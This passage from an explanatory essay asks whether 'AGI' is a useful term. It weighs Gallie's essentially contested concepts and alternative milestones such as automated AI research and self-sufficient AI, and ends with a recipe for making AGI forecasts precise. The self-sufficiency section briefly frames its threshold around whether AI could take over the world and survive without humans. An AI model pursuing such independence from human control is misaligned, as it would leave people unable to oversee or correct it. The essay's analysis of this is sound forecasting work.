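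They add that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world and not just a machine. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can settle the question. They conclude that businesses and governments have no reason to act differently when a company announces AGI. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likewise told Science News that he doesn't think it matters whether AI models are generally intelligent. The article suggests that cost may matter more, noting that running o3 on a single ARC puzzle could cost about $3,000 in its less efficient setting.

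Brockman's claim about Astra created no new duties, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the model's "critical" cybersecurity rating did slow its release. A threshold can therefore matter immediately if it concerns a specific danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for one exception to their slow timetable, which is AI that improves itself at an ever faster rate. They doubt this will happen, but admit that they could be wrong and recommend early warning systems. They point out that definitions of AGI would not provide the warning, because a machine could meet one without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting one.

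### The case for keeping it

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone driving there from New York knows to head west, even if people disagree about where the Bay Area begins. Near the end of the journey, "the Bay Area" is too vague a destination, and the driver needs an address. That doesn't mean the Bay Area was never a real place or that driving west was a mistake.

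The comparison is a good answer to people who say that AGI was always meaningless, but a weaker one to Toner, who agrees that the term was useful when AGI was far off. She and Irving could both accept that people now need more precise terms.

Another defence of the term, used by Chen and colleagues, is that a word can have clear cases without a sharp boundary. When a vague word such as "old" needs a boundary, people can choose one for a particular purpose. A pension scheme may start paying people at 67, but that doesn't mean everyone becomes old on that birthday.

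This defence works less well for AGI than for age, because age has only one scale. If one machine knows law and medicine but learns slowly, and another knows very little but learns fast, people can reasonably disagree about which is closer to AGI. Choosing a cut-off does not help until they agree on what to measure.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes about words have no end even though nobody involved is confused. His examples included "art", "democracy" and "social justice". To explain how this can happen, he imagined a sport like skittles in which each team specialises in one quality of bowling, such as speed, direction or spin. The sport has no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best.

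Supporters of the fastest team call it the champions, and supporters of the most accurate team say the same of theirs. Both groups agree that speed and accuracy matter, but they disagree about which matters more. Each can point to real evidence, such as a brilliant throw, and sometimes win over the other's supporters, but no such evidence can establish how much speed should count.

Gallie listed seven conditions for an essentially contested concept.

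| Condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Yes. Even people who fear AGI consider it a great technical achievement |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes. They include knowledge, reasoning and learning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first |
| What counts can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways | Yes. ARC Prize designs new tests as machines master the old ones |
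| Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use | Mostly. Jensen Huang announced AGI without giving a definition to defend |
| All sides recognise the same original example | Partly. Most start from the human mind, but Legg and Hutter do not |
| Competition between the uses may help to develop what the original example achieved | Possibly. It has at least led to better tests |

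Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support the first condition in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), where they call AGI a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Brave" is also a thick concept, since someone who calls a firefighter brave is saying that she faced danger and praising her for it. In the same way, someone who calls a machine AGI is saying what it can do and implying that those are the abilities that matter.

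Gallie added the last two conditions to exclude words that only hide a confusion. If two people argue about whether a town has a bank, but one means a place to keep money and the other a riverside, the argument ends when they notice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's idea to AGI but leaves open whether the rival camps share an original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, although LeCun and his co-authors deny that it is general. For democracy, Gallie accepted a long and varied tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality as the original example. By that loose standard, the human mind is probably a good enough example for AGI.

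*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* predicts that better AI will not by itself end the dispute over what AGI means, which would make sense if AGI is an essentially contested concept. But a machine that surpassed people at every mental ability, every job and every kind of learning would meet nearly every definition, however people ranked those criteria. Only someone with a further requirement, such as consciousness, could still object.

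People can also make decisions without ending the dispute. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) gives the example of medical teachers, who argue about "professionalism" with evidence and passion but rarely agree. Medical schools still have to decide which students may become doctors, so they set a standard and revise it later if it works badly.

### Four possible replacements

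**Transformative AI** usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A collection of narrow programs could qualify, so the term avoids the argument over what intelligence is. Economists could look for the change in growth and employment statistics, but they might not recognise it until long afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor note that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. No single year's figures would have revealed it. Toner prefers to look at energy use, because a huge transformation might not show up clearly in the usual economic statistics. "Transformative AI" is a reasonable term for long-term planning, but it has no clear threshold and is little help to a regulator who must decide about a new model this month.

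Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term **powerful AI**. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his description includes proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels, building difficult software from scratch, acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. Mathematicians can check a proof, but critics may never agree on whether a novel is extremely good. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the description mixes capability with power, which people can grant or withhold. A system with no internet access cannot order materials, however capable it is. Testers could solve this problem by specifying which tools the system may use. They would still have trouble with a system whose abilities are jagged, such as one that proved theorems but wrote dull novels, because it would meet only part of the description.

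**Fully automated AI research** is more specific. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI would have to do all four without people. Companies can check this best because they know how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time and how much they spend on computing instead of staff. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and that independent organisations estimate others from public information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already covers several of these measures, including how researchers use their time.

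The evidence so far shows partial automation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Whole projects are harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently found but the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

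Milestones short of full automation share some of the problems of the term AGI. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had developed an "automated research intern". The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated only a 43% chance that a related milestone had been met, largely because it required an "autonomous" system and it was unclear whether OpenAI's qualified. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic also reports measures of automation but has not proposed a level at which they would trigger limits. Full automation is a clearer threshold, though people would still have to decide whether a researcher who only sets the overall goal is part of the research.

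**Self-sufficient AI** is the most concrete of the four. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the term in January 2026 for a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz and manufacture chips. Being able to do this work in theory would not be enough, because if people still ran the power stations, the AI population might not survive without them.

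Researchers could count the people whose work AI still depends on, since nobody can run the literal test. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions and says she would like someone to track it. She expects a period in which robots do most of the work and it is unclear whether the few remaining people are essential.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years. They use the same definition, so their disagreement is factual. Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands or last long enough between repairs. He also thinks chip factories depend on skills that workers have never written down. Cotra expects AI to learn many of those skills through training or trial and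 error. Progress in robotics, or a lack of it, could change either person's mind.

This makes self-sufficiency a much better subject for a forecast than AGI, but it cannot replace AGI for every purpose. Cotra chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and machines would need to be self-sufficient to survive without us. A government worried about unemployment would need a milestone that comes much earlier. Replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", as has been proposed, would serve more purposes but keep more of AGI's vagueness.

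### How to make a claim about AGI precise

OpenAI's 46% figure is more informative than a statement that its agents are "close to AGI", because it gives the type and length of the tasks, the amount of human help and the success rate. People can make predictions about AGI more precise in a similar way. Suppose a chief executive says, "We will have AGI by the end of 2028." A more precise version might specify:

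- **Ability:** learning and doing office jobs
- **Reference group:** the median new employee in each job
- **Conditions:** one AI system, with two weeks of training, the same software as the employees and no human help
- **Threshold:** matching the reference group in at least 45 of 50 jobs

The sentence then becomes: "By the end of 2028, a single AI system will match the median new employee in at least 45 of 50 randomly chosen office jobs, after the same two weeks of training, with the same software and no human help."

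An outside organisation should choose the jobs after the developer has finished the system, so that the developer cannot prepare for them. Using 50 jobs makes a lucky pass unlikely. A system that could learn only 80% of all office jobs would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at 45 or more. The organisation would still have to decide how to measure performance in each job, perhaps by asking experienced managers to judge the work without knowing whether a person or the system did it.

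The new sentence leaves out physical work, which some people think AGI must include. They could deny that the system the sentence describes would be AGI and still bet on whether anyone will build it by 2028.
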